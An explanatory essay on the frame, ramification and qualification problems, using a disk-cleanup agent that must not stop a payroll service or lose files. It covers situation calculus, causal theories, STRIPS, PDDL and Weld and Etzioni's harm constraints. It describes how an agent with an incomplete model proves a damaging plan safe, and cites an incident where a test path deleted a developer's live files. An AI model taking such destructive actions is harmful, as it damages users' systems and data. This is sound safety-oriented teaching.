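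The frame default was made workable by a style of programming now called *answer set programming*, in which every conclusion needs a rule that produces it. One rule leads from a loaded gun and a shot to a death, but it can't be used in reverse to infer from survival that the gun was unloaded. No other rule unloads the gun, so the strange history never arises. A solver can also list every outcome that a set of rules allows, so a builder can check for odd ones. Circumscription has no general procedure even for counting the minimal histories. By 2001 the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed.

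These repairs all address spurious changes, such as the gun unloading itself, but none helps when the premises omit a real effect. If no rule connects cache with payroll, the solver will list exactly one outcome for deleting cache, in which payroll is still running.

### Successor state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a solution that works in classical logic. The *situation calculus* is the notation of situations and actions used above. Reiter defines a situation as a sequence of actions from a starting point S₀, not as a complete state of the universe.

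The method goes fluent by fluent. The builder collects every way an action can make the fluent true and every way an action can make it false. The fluent then holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it held before and the action does not make it false. It holds in no other case. Vaezian (2019), in *On the Role of Possibility in Action Execution and Knowledge*, gives the general form of these *successor state axioms*:

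F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here ≡ means "if and only if", γ⁺(a, s) is the condition under which doing a in s makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) is the condition under which it makes F false. For the disk, with i standing for any item, the axioms are:

exists(i, do(a, s)) ≡ exists(i, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(i)

on_tape(i, do(a, s)) ≡ (a = copy(i) ∧ exists(i, s)) ∨ on_tape(i, s)

running(payroll, do(a, s)) ≡ running(payroll, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(cache)

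No action brings a deleted item back, so the axiom for `exists` has no γ⁺. No action removes a tape copy, so the axiom for `on_tape` has no γ⁻.

For three files, the three lines expand into seven axioms, one for each fluent, which replace all 35 frame axioms and the seven effect statements. For 1,000 files, the same three lines would expand into 2,001 axioms, in place of 3,999,999 frame axioms.

The agent can check a plan by *regression*, which means replacing a fluent after the last action with the right-hand side of its axiom, and repeating this until only facts about S₀ remain. In the safe plan, payroll is running after the agent deletes paper if and only if it was running before the deletion and deleting paper is a different action from deleting cache. It was running before the deletion if and only if it was running at S₀ and copying paper is a different action from deleting cache. Both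 actions differ from deleting cache, and payroll was running at S₀, so it is running at the end. Deleting paper is also a different action from copying it, so paper is on tape at the end if and only if it was on tape after the copying step. It was, because paper existed at S₀ when the agent copied it.

These proofs also assume that different names refer to different things. Payroll survives the deletion of paper only if delete(paper) and delete(cache) are different actions. In logic, two names can refer to the same thing unless a premise rules it out, so the builder adds *unique names axioms* stating that they don't. On a real file system, those axioms can be false. In the incident with the Windows junctions, a path inside the test environment and a path to the developer's live files led to the same place, so deleting the files at one path deleted them at the other.

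Conditions for success need similar care. Many theories state in a separate axiom that an item can be copied only if it exists, and leave that condition out of the axiom for `on_tape`. If the agent deletes paper and then tries to copy it, the shortened axiom implies that paper ends up on tape. Reiter called the result a *ghost situation*, an imaginary one that follows an impossible action, and excluded such situations from consideration. But a checker that tests only the final situation, and not whether each action was possible, would pass a plan that destroys paper. Vaezian proposes reading do(a, s) as the result of attempting a, so that the theory no longer assumes the action succeeds. In the disk's axiom, the condition exists(i, s) makes copying succeed only if the item exists.

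### The completeness assumption

A successor state axiom requires more than the known effects of actions. "Deleting cache stops payroll" leaves open whether other actions stop it too. To get from "if" to "if and only if", the builder also needs the converse, that if payroll was running before an action but not after it, the action was deleting cache. Statements like this are called *explanation closure axioms*, because they list the only possible explanations for a change.

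*Explanation Closure, Action Closure* describes how Reiter derived these closure axioms from the effect axioms and merged the two into "if and only if" statements. The derivation is valid only if the known effects cover every way the relevant changes can happen. This condition, the *completeness assumption*, is a claim about the world that cannot be checked by logic alone.

Reiter called the solution "simple" in his paper's title but added "(sometimes)". It suits actions with definite results that the builder can state directly, in terms of the action and the situation before it. Indirect effects fit this form less easily, which according to Lifschitz is why the RCS Advisor used the frame default instead. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list further limits of the basic situation calculus. It cannot represent how long actions take, simultaneous actions, continuous change, or hidden actions by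 outsiders, such as a colleague erasing a tape while the agent is working.

Now return to the builder who has never heard that payroll uses cache. That builder knows of nothing that stops payroll, so the axiom becomes:

running(payroll, do(a, s)) ≡ running(payroll, s)

Under this axiom, no action can stop payroll. The agent can therefore prove in one valid step that deleting cache is harmless, but the axiom is false because deleting cache does stop payroll. Deleting cache also reaches the target with one action, while the safe plan takes two, so an agent that looks for the shortest plan it can prove safe will choose the one that stops payroll.

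Still, a successor state axiom makes the false premise easy to find. Few operators would read 35 frame axioms, but anyone who runs payroll could read this one line and object that many other things can stop payroll. For each fluent that a constraint depends on, the builder can ask the person who knows it best whether the axiom lists everything that can change it.

### Adding time, and updating only what changes

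The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced, places events on a timeline. The builder states which events happen and when, and which fluents each event *initiates* (makes true) or *terminates* (makes false). A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it. A fluent that is true at the start holds until an event terminates it.

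The builder then turns these lists into "if and only if" statements, as with successor state axioms. In Vaezian's account, treating the lists of what events initiate and terminate as complete assumes that actions have no unexpected effects, while treating the list of what happens as complete assumes that no unexpected events occur.

The distinction helps explain why a constraint failed. Suppose the agent copies paper to tape at two o'clock and deletes it from the disk at four, but a maintenance job overwrites the tape at three. The model wrongly concludes that paper is still on tape at five. If the builder knew that the job would run but not that it overwrites tapes, someone needs to read what the job does. If the builder knew what the job does but not that it would run that afternoon, someone needs to check the schedule.

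The *fluent calculus* reduces the computation needed to work out the whole next state. Successor state axioms are short to write, but a program that uses them to compute that state has to apply one axiom for every fluent, including those that stay the same. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, describes successor state axioms as solving the representational side of the frame problem but not the inferential side. In the fluent calculus, a state is a collection of facts, and the axiom for an action specifies which facts to remove and which to add. All other facts carry over, much as in the planning system STRIPS. On the disk with 1,000 files, deleting an ordinary file means removing one fact instead of evaluating 2,001 axioms.

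This works neatly only if the action's description determines which facts change. *Towards State Update Axioms* (Thielscher 1998) excludes actions with *open effects*, such as a bomb that destroys whatever is nearby. A command that deletes everything in a folder is similar, and software agents use such commands often. A successor state axiom can describe that command easily: an item exists afterwards if it existed before and was not in the folder. But nobody can list the facts to remove without knowing what the folder contains.

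### Turning silence into "unknown"

The methods differ much less in what they conclude from a missing effect than in how they are written.

| Method | What the builder writes about change | Payroll after deleting cache, if nobody recorded the link |
|---|---|---|
| Effects only | each known effect | unknown |
| Explicit frame axioms | each effect and each non-effect | unknown if no axiom covers the pair, otherwise running |
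| Minimised abnormality | each effect and one persistence rule | running |
| Successor state axioms | one axiom for each fluent | running |
| Event calculus | what each event initiates and terminates | running |
| Fluent calculus | facts to add and remove for each action | running |

Every concise method saves space by assuming that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless the model states otherwise. This assumption is reasonable for most facts. But if the model omits an action's harmful effect on a fact that a safety constraint protects, the agent can prove that the harm will not occur.

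The alternative is to let the model treat a fluent as unknown after an action. Erik Sandewall's work on the shooting problem does this with *occlusion*. The builder marks a fluent as free to change during an action, and persistence applies only to unmarked fluents. Some versions of the event calculus can similarly "release" a fluent from persistence. These devices let a builder record a known uncertainty, such as that copying sometimes fails. But the logic keeps the marks to a minimum, so an unmarked fluent still persists, and a builder who has never connected cache with payroll would have no reason to mark payroll.

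For protected fluents, the builder can reverse the default, so that a fluent is unknown after an action unless someone has checked that pair. The builder's faulty payroll axiom then becomes:

checked(a) → [running(payroll, do(a, s)) ≡ running(payroll, s)]

Suppose the builder has checked the three copy actions but none of the deletions. Payroll's status is then unknown after any deletion, as it was when nobody knew which item payroll depends on, and the remedy is the same. Once the operator confirms that payroll doesn't use paper, the agent can prove that the safe plan is safe. It still can't prove that deleting cache is safe, so it leaves cache alone.

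The drawback is that someone has to check action-fluent pairs again, as with explicit frame axioms, but only for protected fluents and actions the agent wants to take. With 1,000 files and payroll as the only protected fluent, there are at most 1,000 deletions to check, and a plan that deletes three files requires three checks. All other fluents can keep the ordinary default. The method also depends on the agent's policy, since an agent that acts unless it can prove harm would go ahead when the answer is "unknown". It can protect only fluents that are in the model.

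### What logicians have solved

Successor state axioms and answer set programs are among the reasons why logicians regard the technical frame problem as more or less solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four complications that a full solution also has to handle, and each has a counterpart on a real disk:

- *Concurrent actions*: the agent deletes paper while the copying is still under way.
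- *Non-deterministic effects*: a copy sometimes fails.
- *Continuous change*: a log file grows while the agent works, so disk use creeps back up.
- *Indirect effects*: payroll stops because cache is gone.

Extended versions of the event calculus cover all four, so these problems are solved in principle. But covering each one makes the theory longer and harder to write correctly, and the basic forms above leave most of them out.

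A default of "no change" is also reasonable only for suitable fluents, and logic doesn't settle which ones those are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by defining every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. The effect of switching the fridge off is then easy to describe in logic, but it changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were.

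Less contrived fluents can cause the same difficulty. If `on_tape(paper)` means that some version of the file is on tape, it will usually stay true for a long time. If it means that the current version is on tape, it becomes false whenever someone edits the file, and an agent that assumes it is still true could lose a day's work. The constraint against destroying unsaved work needs the stricter meaning, which is riskier to assume persists.

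## Stating an action's indirect effects

The successor state axiom for payroll includes only one action, deleting cache, which is enough if deletion is the only way to lose cache. On a real disk, the agent might also move cache, empty its folder, or restore an older snapshot of the disk, and each of these would stop payroll too. A builder who lists effects action by action has to include the effect on payroll under every such action, along with the effects on anything that depends on payroll. The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of predicting indirect effects without writing all of them into the description of each action. Language models often miss such effects too.

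A short rule can describe a long list of indirect effects. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives the example of a large C program, where it is hard to work out which other pointers change when the value of one pointer changes. Yet the rule behind these changes is just that all pointers to the same place in memory have the same value.

A builder also has to decide where an action's effects end. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, imagines someone switching off a light. In the dark, a person runs into a chair, which falls into a television, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. Thielscher's informal advice is that one step of the model should cover whatever happens until somebody has a chance to intervene. If payroll crashes the moment cache disappears, the crash is an effect of the deletion. If payroll reads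 cache only at midnight, the crash is a later event, because the operator has until then to restore cache from tape.

### A room with two air ducts

The obvious remedy is to give the model general facts about how conditions in the world depend on one another, and let the agent infer the indirect effects. *Reasoning About Action II* (Ginsberg and Smith, 1988) applies this to a living room with two air ducts in the floor. The room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. A plant stands on duct 2, and a robot moves the television onto duct 1.

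Ginsberg and Smith's method adds the action's direct effect to the description of the room and keeps as much of the old description as is still consistent with it. The robot can give up either "the room is not stuffy", as most people would expect, or "the plant is on duct 2", as if the ventilation had blown the plant away. The description gives no reason to prefer either outcome, so Ginsberg and Smith had the robot discard both sentences. It then knows neither whether the room is stuffy nor where the plant is.

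Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, objected that a robot that keeps discarding doubtful facts knows less and less. Winslett also showed that the method's predictions depend on how the description is written. For example, if the description omits "the room is not stuffy", even though this follows from the other sentences, the method predicts only one outcome, in which the room becomes stuffy.

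Winslett proposed minimising changes to the world itself instead of changes to its description. This removed the dependence on wording, but the method still allowed both outcomes for the blocked ducts and gave worse results in other cases. In one, the television is on duct 1, a bird cage is on duct 2, and a newspaper and a magazine are on the floor. When the robot moves the television to the floor, the method allows six outcomes, and in three of them the bird cage moves to duct 1 by itself. The method permits these outcomes because they leave something else unchanged, such as duct 1 being blocked.

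Ranking the fluents prevents the hopping bird cage, because the model then changes an object's location only if changing the stuffiness cannot satisfy the constraints. But Thielscher showed that a simple ranking into two classes does not work in general. In an electric circuit, a switch should change less readily than the light bulb it controls. If a relay can pull the same switch open, however, the switch must also change as readily as a bulb does. With only two classes, the model predicts that a different switch might move by itself, which would prevent the relay from activating.

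### Effects and preconditions

The constraint for payroll is simpler. If payroll runs, cache exists. A *state constraint* like this holds in every possible state of the world. If the agent tries to delete cache while payroll is running, either payroll must stop or the deletion must fail for the constraint to hold.

Linux usually lets a user delete a file that a running program has open, while Windows often refuses. The same constraint can therefore explain why payroll stops on one machine and why the deletion fails on another. Ginsberg and Smith found the same ambiguity in an older example about a car with a potato in its tailpipe. An engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, so turning the key either does nothing or blows the potato out. They remarked that a potato in the space shuttle's exhaust nozzle surely wouldn't prevent take-off.

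Lin and Reiter (1994) distinguished two roles for state constraints in *State Constraints Revisited*. A *ramification constraint* yields indirect effects, and a *qualification constraint* yields preconditions, which must hold for an action to be possible. Thielscher points out in *Reasoning About Actions* that nobody can tell which kind a constraint is from its form. The builder has to supply that from knowledge of the domain.

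Ginsberg and Smith had similarly asked the builder to list, for each action, the constraints that can block it. The program works out the action's result while ignoring those constraints, then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the action fails. In the living room, a move can be blocked by the constraint that two objects can't occupy the same place, so the robot can put the television on duct 1 but not on duct 2, where the plant is.

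The same constraint can also yield an indirect effect in one situation and a precondition in another. Suppose cache is already gone and the operator tries to restart payroll. If the payroll constraint yields only indirect effects, the model predicts that restarting payroll brings cache back. An agent that believed this might delete cache, assuming it could easily undo the damage. The constraint should yield an indirect effect when cache disappears and a precondition when payroll starts.

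### From "implied" to "caused"

"If payroll runs, the cache exists" and "if the cache does not exist, payroll is not running" are logically equivalent. But losing the cache stops payroll, whereas starting payroll doesn't create the cache. In the mid-1990s, several researchers concluded that a model needs to represent the direction of causation explicitly.

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, added a predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which need not be specified, causes the fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. Lin's example is a suitcase with two latches that springs open when both are up. Suppose the first latch is down, the second is up, and someone flips the first. A plain constraint, "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open", would allow the second latch to snap down and keep the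 suitcase closed. Lin's rule is:

up(latch1, s) ∧ up(latch2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

A fluent changes only if something causes it to. The rule causes the suitcase to open, and nothing causes the second latch to move, so the latch stays up. For payroll, the corresponding rule is:

¬exists(cache, s) → Caused(running(payroll), false, s)

The rule doesn't mention any action, so it applies no matter how cache was lost. In a 1998 online discussion with Lin, Sandewall remarked that much of the recent work used an operator that exempts a fluent from persistence. Sandewall's own occlusion does this too, but Lin's rule also determines which value the fluent takes.

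McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, summed up their own proposal as replacing the word "implied" with "caused". An indirect effect must be a change that the action causes, and an action is impossible if it implies a change that it doesn't cause. They wrote a causal law as a one-way rule, which for payroll is:

¬exists(cache) ⇒ ¬running(payroll)

Unlike an ordinary "if … then", this rule can't be used backwards to get from a running payroll service to an existing cache.

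To find what can follow an action, take a candidate for the next state. Collect the facts that are the same in the old state and the candidate, and add the action's direct effects. Then derive everything that follows from these by logic and the causal laws. The candidate is a possible next state if the result is exactly the candidate's own list of facts. In symbols, with S for the old state, S′ for the candidate, E for the direct effects and C for the causal laws:

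S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

Here L stands for any fluent or its negation, and ⊢_C means "allows one to derive, using the laws in C".

Now suppose the agent deletes cache while payroll is running. There are three candidates worth checking:

- *Cache gone, payroll stopped, all else unchanged.* The deletion removes cache, and the causal law then stops payroll. Everything else is among the unchanged facts, so this candidate passes.
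- *Cache gone, payroll still running.* The unchanged facts include payroll running, but the causal law implies that it has stopped. The contradiction rules this candidate out.
- *Cache gone, payroll stopped, paper gone too.* Neither the unchanged facts, the deletion nor the law accounts for the loss of paper, so this candidate fails.

The same law also correctly rules out restarting payroll while cache is missing. Nothing would cause cache to reappear, and if it stayed missing, the law would keep payroll stopped, contradicting the direct effect of the restart. Restarting payroll is therefore impossible until someone restores cache. The builder doesn't have to write this precondition down, because it follows from the rule about the deletion. McCain and Turner make the same point with a turkey. Being dead causes a turkey not to walk, so shooting a walking turkey stops it, but nobody can make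 a dead turkey walk.

### When the smallest change is wrong

Thielscher wrote causal knowledge in the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", meaning that when effect ε occurs and condition Φ holds, the further effect ρ follows. The program first applies the action's direct effects, which may leave the state violating some constraint. It then applies the causal relationships one by one until every constraint holds again.

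The builder doesn't have to write these relationships by hand. The program can generate them from the state constraints together with a list of which fluents can influence which. The payroll constraint fails only when payroll is running and cache is missing. If the list contains only the influence of cache on payroll, the program generates one relationship:

¬exists(cache) causes ¬running(payroll) if ⊤

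The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds. There is no relationship in the other direction, because the builder did not list payroll as an influence on cache.

Working step by step matters when something happens briefly and leaves a lasting trace. Thielscher's circuit has three switches, a light bulb, a relay and a light detector. At the start, switch 1 is open, switches 2 and 3 are closed, and everything else is off. The circuit obeys four constraints:

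- The bulb is on exactly when switches 1 and 2 are closed.
- The relay is active exactly when switches 1 and 3 are closed.
- When the relay is active, it holds switch 2 open.
- When the bulb is on, the detector is on, and once triggered the detector stays on.

Closing switch 1 activates the relay, which pulls switch 2 open, so the bulb ends up off. But both switches are closed for an instant before switch 2 opens, and the bulb may flash. The detector may or may not register the flash, so there are two possible outcomes.

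Switch 1, switch 2 and the relay change whether or not the detector comes on. If it does come on, that is a fourth change, so a method that minimises change rejects this outcome. The method therefore predicts that the detector will certainly stay off, which Thielscher calls too optimistic. McCain and Turner's definition gives the same wrong answer. The bulb is off both at the start and at the end, so neither state contains a cause for the detector to come on.

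Something similar could happen on the disk if a repair program restores cache from tape as soon as it disappears. Payroll may keep running, or it may look for cache while it is missing, crash and stay down. An agent that compares only the states before and after would find cache in both and conclude that payroll keeps running. An agent that applies the effects one at a time would find both outcomes and, if it needs a proof of safety, would leave cache alone.

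If the step-by-step method takes the steps in the wrong order, it can also predict harm that would not occur. In an example Thielscher gave later, a bowl of soup sits on a table, and two people lift both sides of the table at once. Lifting only one side would spill the soup. If the program updates the left side before the right, it passes through a state in which only the left side is in the air, and may wrongly predict a stain from spilled soup. To avoid this, the program should apply immediate effects, such as a side of the table being in the air once it leaves the ground, before effects that take time, such as soup spilling. Similarly, if one command replaces cache with a new version without any gap, the model should finish the replacement before checking whether payroll has lost its file.

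### Laws of the world and requirements

A causal law, which describes what happens, can look like a safety constraint, which describes what must not happen, when both are written down. McCain and Turner take an example from Lin and Reiter in which an emperor decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow too. If the decree is modelled as a ramification constraint, painting the first block changes the colour of the second. If it is modelled as a qualification constraint, painting the first block is impossible.

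McCain and Turner prefer the second version, which is sensible if everyone obeys the emperor. But someone can still paint a forbidden block yellow. Neither version contains a state in which both blocks are yellow, so neither can be used to predict what happens when somebody disobeys.

If a builder enters a requirement as a law of the world, the model will predict that nothing can violate it. This warning for safety work is an inference from the distinction and not a result in either paper.

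Suppose the builder writes "payroll always runs" as a law. If the model also contains the causal rule for payroll, deleting cache would leave payroll both running and stopped, so the deletion has no possible next state and the model treats it as impossible. A planner won't include an impossible action in a plan, but the real computer will still carry out the command if it is given. Ginsberg and Smith treat an action with no possible result as one that changes nothing, and an agent that followed this convention would predict no harm from trying the deletion. If the causal rule is missing, the model predicts that payroll keeps running.

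The rule against losing items fails even more badly. As a ramification constraint, it would be:

⊤ ⇒ exists(paper) ∨ on_tape(paper)

Suppose the agent deletes the file paper without copying it first. The law requires paper to be on the disk or on tape, so once it is gone from the disk, the model derives that it is on tape. This is the only possible next state under McCain and Turner's definition. The model therefore predicts that deleting the only copy of a file creates a backup, just as painting one block recolours the other. The agent can then "prove" that deleting paper straight away is safe, and choose it as the shorter plan.

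The builder can avoid this by keeping laws and requirements in separate lists. The agent uses the laws to predict the next state, then checks that state against the requirements. A simple test is to search the model for a plan that breaks each requirement. In the disk example, the search should return deleting cache and deleting paper. If it finds no plan for a requirement that the operator knows how to break, either the requirement is wrongly listed as a law or the model is missing an effect.

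### Listing effects or stating causes

The builder can list every indirect effect under each action that causes it. Weld and Etzioni's planner requires this because it doesn't allow general axioms about the domain. The alternative is to state each causal rule once and let a program work out the consequences.

Suppose that 20 services need cache and that five commands can remove it.

| | Effects listed under each action | Causal rules stated once |
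|---|---|---|
| Statements needed for the indirect effects | 100 | 20 |
| Another service that needs cache | 5 more statements | 1 more rule |
| Another command that removes cache | 20 more statements | none |
| One statement left out | harm hidden for one service under one command | harm hidden for one service under all five commands |

The difference can be much larger. Thielscher considers a switch shared by n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. If each description of an action must give all its effects for one combination of switch positions, the shared switch needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions. The alternative is to write 4n causal relationships. For ten circuits, that means 2,048 descriptions or 40 causal relationships. Much of this gap comes from having to describe complete combinations. A format that allows separate conditional effects would need only a few entries for each bulb,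 though the builder would still have to repeat them for every action that can move the switch.

Causal rules are also easier to maintain. Adding a constraint to a model that lists each action's complete effects may mean rewriting every existing description, while Thielscher's method requires no changes to existing causal relationships.

A builder can also write causal rules and still give the planner simple lists of effects. Lin's 2003 program does this translation automatically. For payroll, the causal rule and the usual persistence give:

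running(payroll, do(a, s)) ≡ running(payroll, s) ∧ exists(cache, do(a, s))

This is not yet a successor state axiom, because the right-hand side refers to the situation after the action. Replacing the last part with the axiom for `exists` gives:

running(payroll, do(a, s)) ≡ running(payroll, s) ∧ exists(cache, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(cache)

Payroll can't have been running without cache, so the middle condition is redundant. Removing it leaves the payroll axiom that the builder previously had to write by hand. If someone later adds a command that moves files to another disk, the builder changes the axiom for `exists`, and the program produces a new payroll axiom that includes the command.

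Lin's program has to apply every rule to every named object, which is a lot of work on a disk with 1,000 files. The builder must also state each action's preconditions in full, so the program would not infer that restarting payroll requires cache. Lin left that to future work.

For safety, the more important difference between the two approaches is how they fail. An incomplete list usually fails for one action. For example, the agent may know that deleting cache stops payroll but not that emptying the folder does, and the operator may not discover the gap until the agent empties the folder. A missing causal rule causes errors for every action it should cover, which is worse but easier to notice, since even the simplest test of deleting cache would reveal it. A rule written in the wrong direction can also produce strange results elsewhere in the model, such as cache reappearing when payroll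 restarts.

Causal rules are usually the better choice for a protected fluent, because the person who runs payroll can check a short list of what payroll needs without knowing every command the agent has. Comparing the derived effects with what that person expects is another check. But as Thielscher notes, no method can derive an indirect effect from a model that contains no indication of it.

### When the safeguard itself can fail

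The safe plan protects paper by copying it to tape, so it depends on the copy succeeding. The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. Ginsberg and Smith divide it into three difficulties: the model's language may be unable to express some conditions, there may be too many to write down, and checking them all before every action may take too long.

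A common answer is to assume that nothing will prevent an action unless there is evidence that something will. This is reasonable when an agent deletes a file to free up space, because if the deletion fails, the disk stays full and the agent can try again. It is dangerous when the agent copies a paper document before destroying the original, because if the copy fails and the agent doesn't notice, it will destroy the only copy.

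The builder can add the conditions that people already know about. If the tape may be full, the axiom for `on_tape` becomes:

on_tape(i, do(a, s)) ≡ (a = copy(i) ∧ exists(i, s) ∧ size(i) ≤ free(s)) ∨ on_tape(i, s)

Here free(s) is the space left on the tape, a new fluent that the model has to track. If the tape has less than 8 GB free, the model predicts that copying paper will not put it on tape, so the agent can no longer prove that the safe plan is safe.

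Even this assumes that a full tape makes the copy fail. The state constraint is that a tape's contents can't exceed its capacity, and it has the same two readings as the payroll constraint. Some backup systems refuse a new file when they are full, while others delete the oldest one to make room. On a system of the second kind, backing up paper could erase the tape copy of old.log. That does no damage while old.log is still on the disk, but if the agent has already deleted it there, the file is lost.

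A failed copy may also have effects. Ginsberg and Smith acknowledge that a constraint can show that an action will fail but not what happens if someone tries it. Predicting that takes a more detailed model. For example, a copy that runs out of space halfway might leave a partial file that the tape index lists under the right name.

Other causes of failure lie outside the model. *Modular-E*, by Kakas, Michael and Miller, separates *endogenous* qualifications, which arise within the model, from *exogenous* ones, which come from outside it. A full tape is endogenous once the model tracks free space, while a dirty drive head is exogenous if nobody has thought to include it. No builder can list every exogenous cause.

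A safeguard can check an action's result more easily than its preconditions. After copying `paper`, the agent can read the tape copy back, compare it with the original, and delete the original only if the two match. This catches a full tape, a dirty drive head and any other fault that leaves the copy unreadable or incomplete. If reading the tape fails, the comparison fails too, and `paper` stays on the disk.

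## Writing and enforcing a constraint in a planning system

A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It needs every action, and any constraint it must respect, described in a format it can process. The usual formats come from *classical planning*, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines as planning in a world the agent can observe completely, where actions have definite results and nothing else changes.

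### Describing what actions do

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated the whole problem as one theorem. It needed an axiom saying that objects stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove this again after every move. STRIPS takes actions out of the logic. Each action has a precondition, an *add list* of facts that become true, and a *delete list* of facts that may no longer be true. The program carries every other fact over to the next state. Deleting cache looks like this:

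- Precondition: exists(cache)
- Add list: nothing
- Delete list: exists(cache), running(payroll)

The modeller doesn't need to mention the other five fluents because the planner, like the concise logical methods, assumes that unlisted fluents don't change. So if the modeller leaves `running(payroll)` off the delete list, the planner will wrongly predict that payroll keeps running.

In the 1970 design, deleting a fact meant only that the program could no longer rely on it, whereas classical planners today treat any fact missing from the state as false. Nilsson and Fikes also planned for the program to store each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on, and to check that those still held before using it. If a modeller had recorded "payroll is running" as depending on "cache exists", any action that removed cache would have withdrawn both facts. Payroll's status would then be unknown,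 which is enough to stop an agent that requires proof of safety before acting.

Edwin Pednault's language ADL added conditional effects and effects that apply to every object of a given kind. These let the modeller describe a command that empties a folder, which is impossible with a plain delete list. The modeller writes that, for every item, if the item is in the folder, it no longer exists after the command.

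PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language of the international planning competitions and includes both kinds of effect. The following PDDL action deletes any item, and stops payroll if the item is cache. (PDDL reserves the word `exists` for "there is", so `on_disk` replaces it.)

```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?i - item)
  :precondition (on_disk ?i)
  :effect (and (not (on_disk ?i))
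               (when (= ?i cache) (not (running payroll)))))
```

The side effect is still written into one action, so a command that moves cache would need its own copy of the last line. *Derived predicates* avoid this repetition. PDDL has included them since version 2.2, according to *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0* by Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues. The modeller could write one rule saying that payroll runs if someone has started it and cache is on the disk, and that rule would cover every command that removes cache.

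However, actions can't change a derived fact directly, because the planner recomputes it in each state. Under this rule, payroll would resume as soon as cache came back, whereas a real service that has crashed usually stays down until someone restarts it. An agent might therefore delete cache, restore it later and wrongly predict that payroll will be running. Derived predicates are safer for facts that depend only on the present state, such as whether the disk is full.

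All these formats describe what actions do and which final state the planner should reach. With them, a designer can forbid an intermediate state only by adding preconditions to the actions that could cause it.

### Forbidding new violations

Weld and Etzioni wanted to state a prohibition once and have the planner apply it to every action. They settled for constraints that a plan either meets or doesn't, after considering two alternatives. With a *utility function*, which scores every state of the world, the agent might have to compare all possible plans to find the best one. They could have engineered simple reactive agents to behave safely, but someone would have to repeat the work for each new goal and each user's idea of harm.

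Their main constraint is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a logical sentence. For the disk, one such constraint is:

dont-disturb(exists(i) ∨ on_tape(i))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and i stands for any item. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's first j actions. Let θ be a *substitution*, which replaces the variables in C with particular objects. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

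if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here ⊨ means "implies". Anything that satisfied C at the start must still satisfy it after every action, but the agent need not fix violations that already existed. In Weld and Etzioni's example, the agent must not make any of Gore's files readable to others. If one of those files is already readable, the agent can leave it that way.

This restriction to new violations keeps constraints from contradicting each other. If one operator requires that payroll always run and another that it never run, no plan can obey both. The corresponding constraints `dont-disturb(running(payroll))` and `dont-disturb(¬running(payroll))` together require only that the agent leave payroll as it was. An agent that does nothing satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint, so any set of them is consistent. If constraints must instead hold throughout some period, no general procedure can decide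 whether a set of them is consistent.

To forbid any change to P, the modeller has to write two separate constraints, one for P(x) and one for ¬P(x), where ¬ means "not". Weld and Etzioni make a small mistake when they try to do this with the single sentence P(x) ∧ ¬P(x), where ∧ means "and". That sentence is never true at the start, so under their definition it forbids nothing.

Even when the constraints are consistent with each other, the agent may not be able to carry out its task without violating one. If the only way to free space is to delete valuable files, `dont-disturb` takes priority and the agent should refuse.

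### Testing each action before adding it

Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards. It picks a goal that the plan doesn't yet achieve, adds an action that achieves it, and treats that action's preconditions as new goals. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. The function violation(E, C) returns the condition under which effect E would break constraint C. For example, making P false breaks P ∨ Q only if Q is false too, so violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q. A result of *false* means that there is no conflict. Otherwise the planner has four options:

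- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start, ignore the threat. Deleting a temporary file that the agent itself created is an example.
- *Confront*: if the effect happens only under some condition, make sure the condition is false when the action runs. Before emptying a folder that contains paper, the agent could move paper out of it.
- *Evade*: make sure that the condition returned by the test is false after the action. The planner works out what must hold beforehand by regression, as with successor state axioms.
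- *Refuse*: leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

On the disk, the planner first needs a goal it can handle, because its model contains only yes-or-no facts. Deleting old.log alone isn't enough, so the goal is equivalent to "paper or cache no longer exists". The test then gives these results:

| Action and effect | Constraint | Result of the test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
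| delete paper: ¬exists(paper) | exists(i) ∨ on_tape(i) | ¬on_tape(paper) | evade by copying paper first |
| delete cache: ¬exists(cache) | exists(i) ∨ on_tape(i) | ¬on_tape(cache) | evade; cache is already on tape |
| delete cache: ¬running(payroll) | exists(i) ∨ on_tape(i) | false | none needed |
| delete cache: ¬running(payroll) | running(payroll) | true | refuse |

If the rule about lost items is the only constraint, the result depends on which deletion the planner tries first. It finds the safe plan if it starts with paper. If it starts with cache, it finds a one-action plan that stops payroll but breaks no constraint, because the rule doesn't cover payroll. Adding dont-disturb(running(payroll)) makes the planner reject deleting cache and try deleting paper instead.

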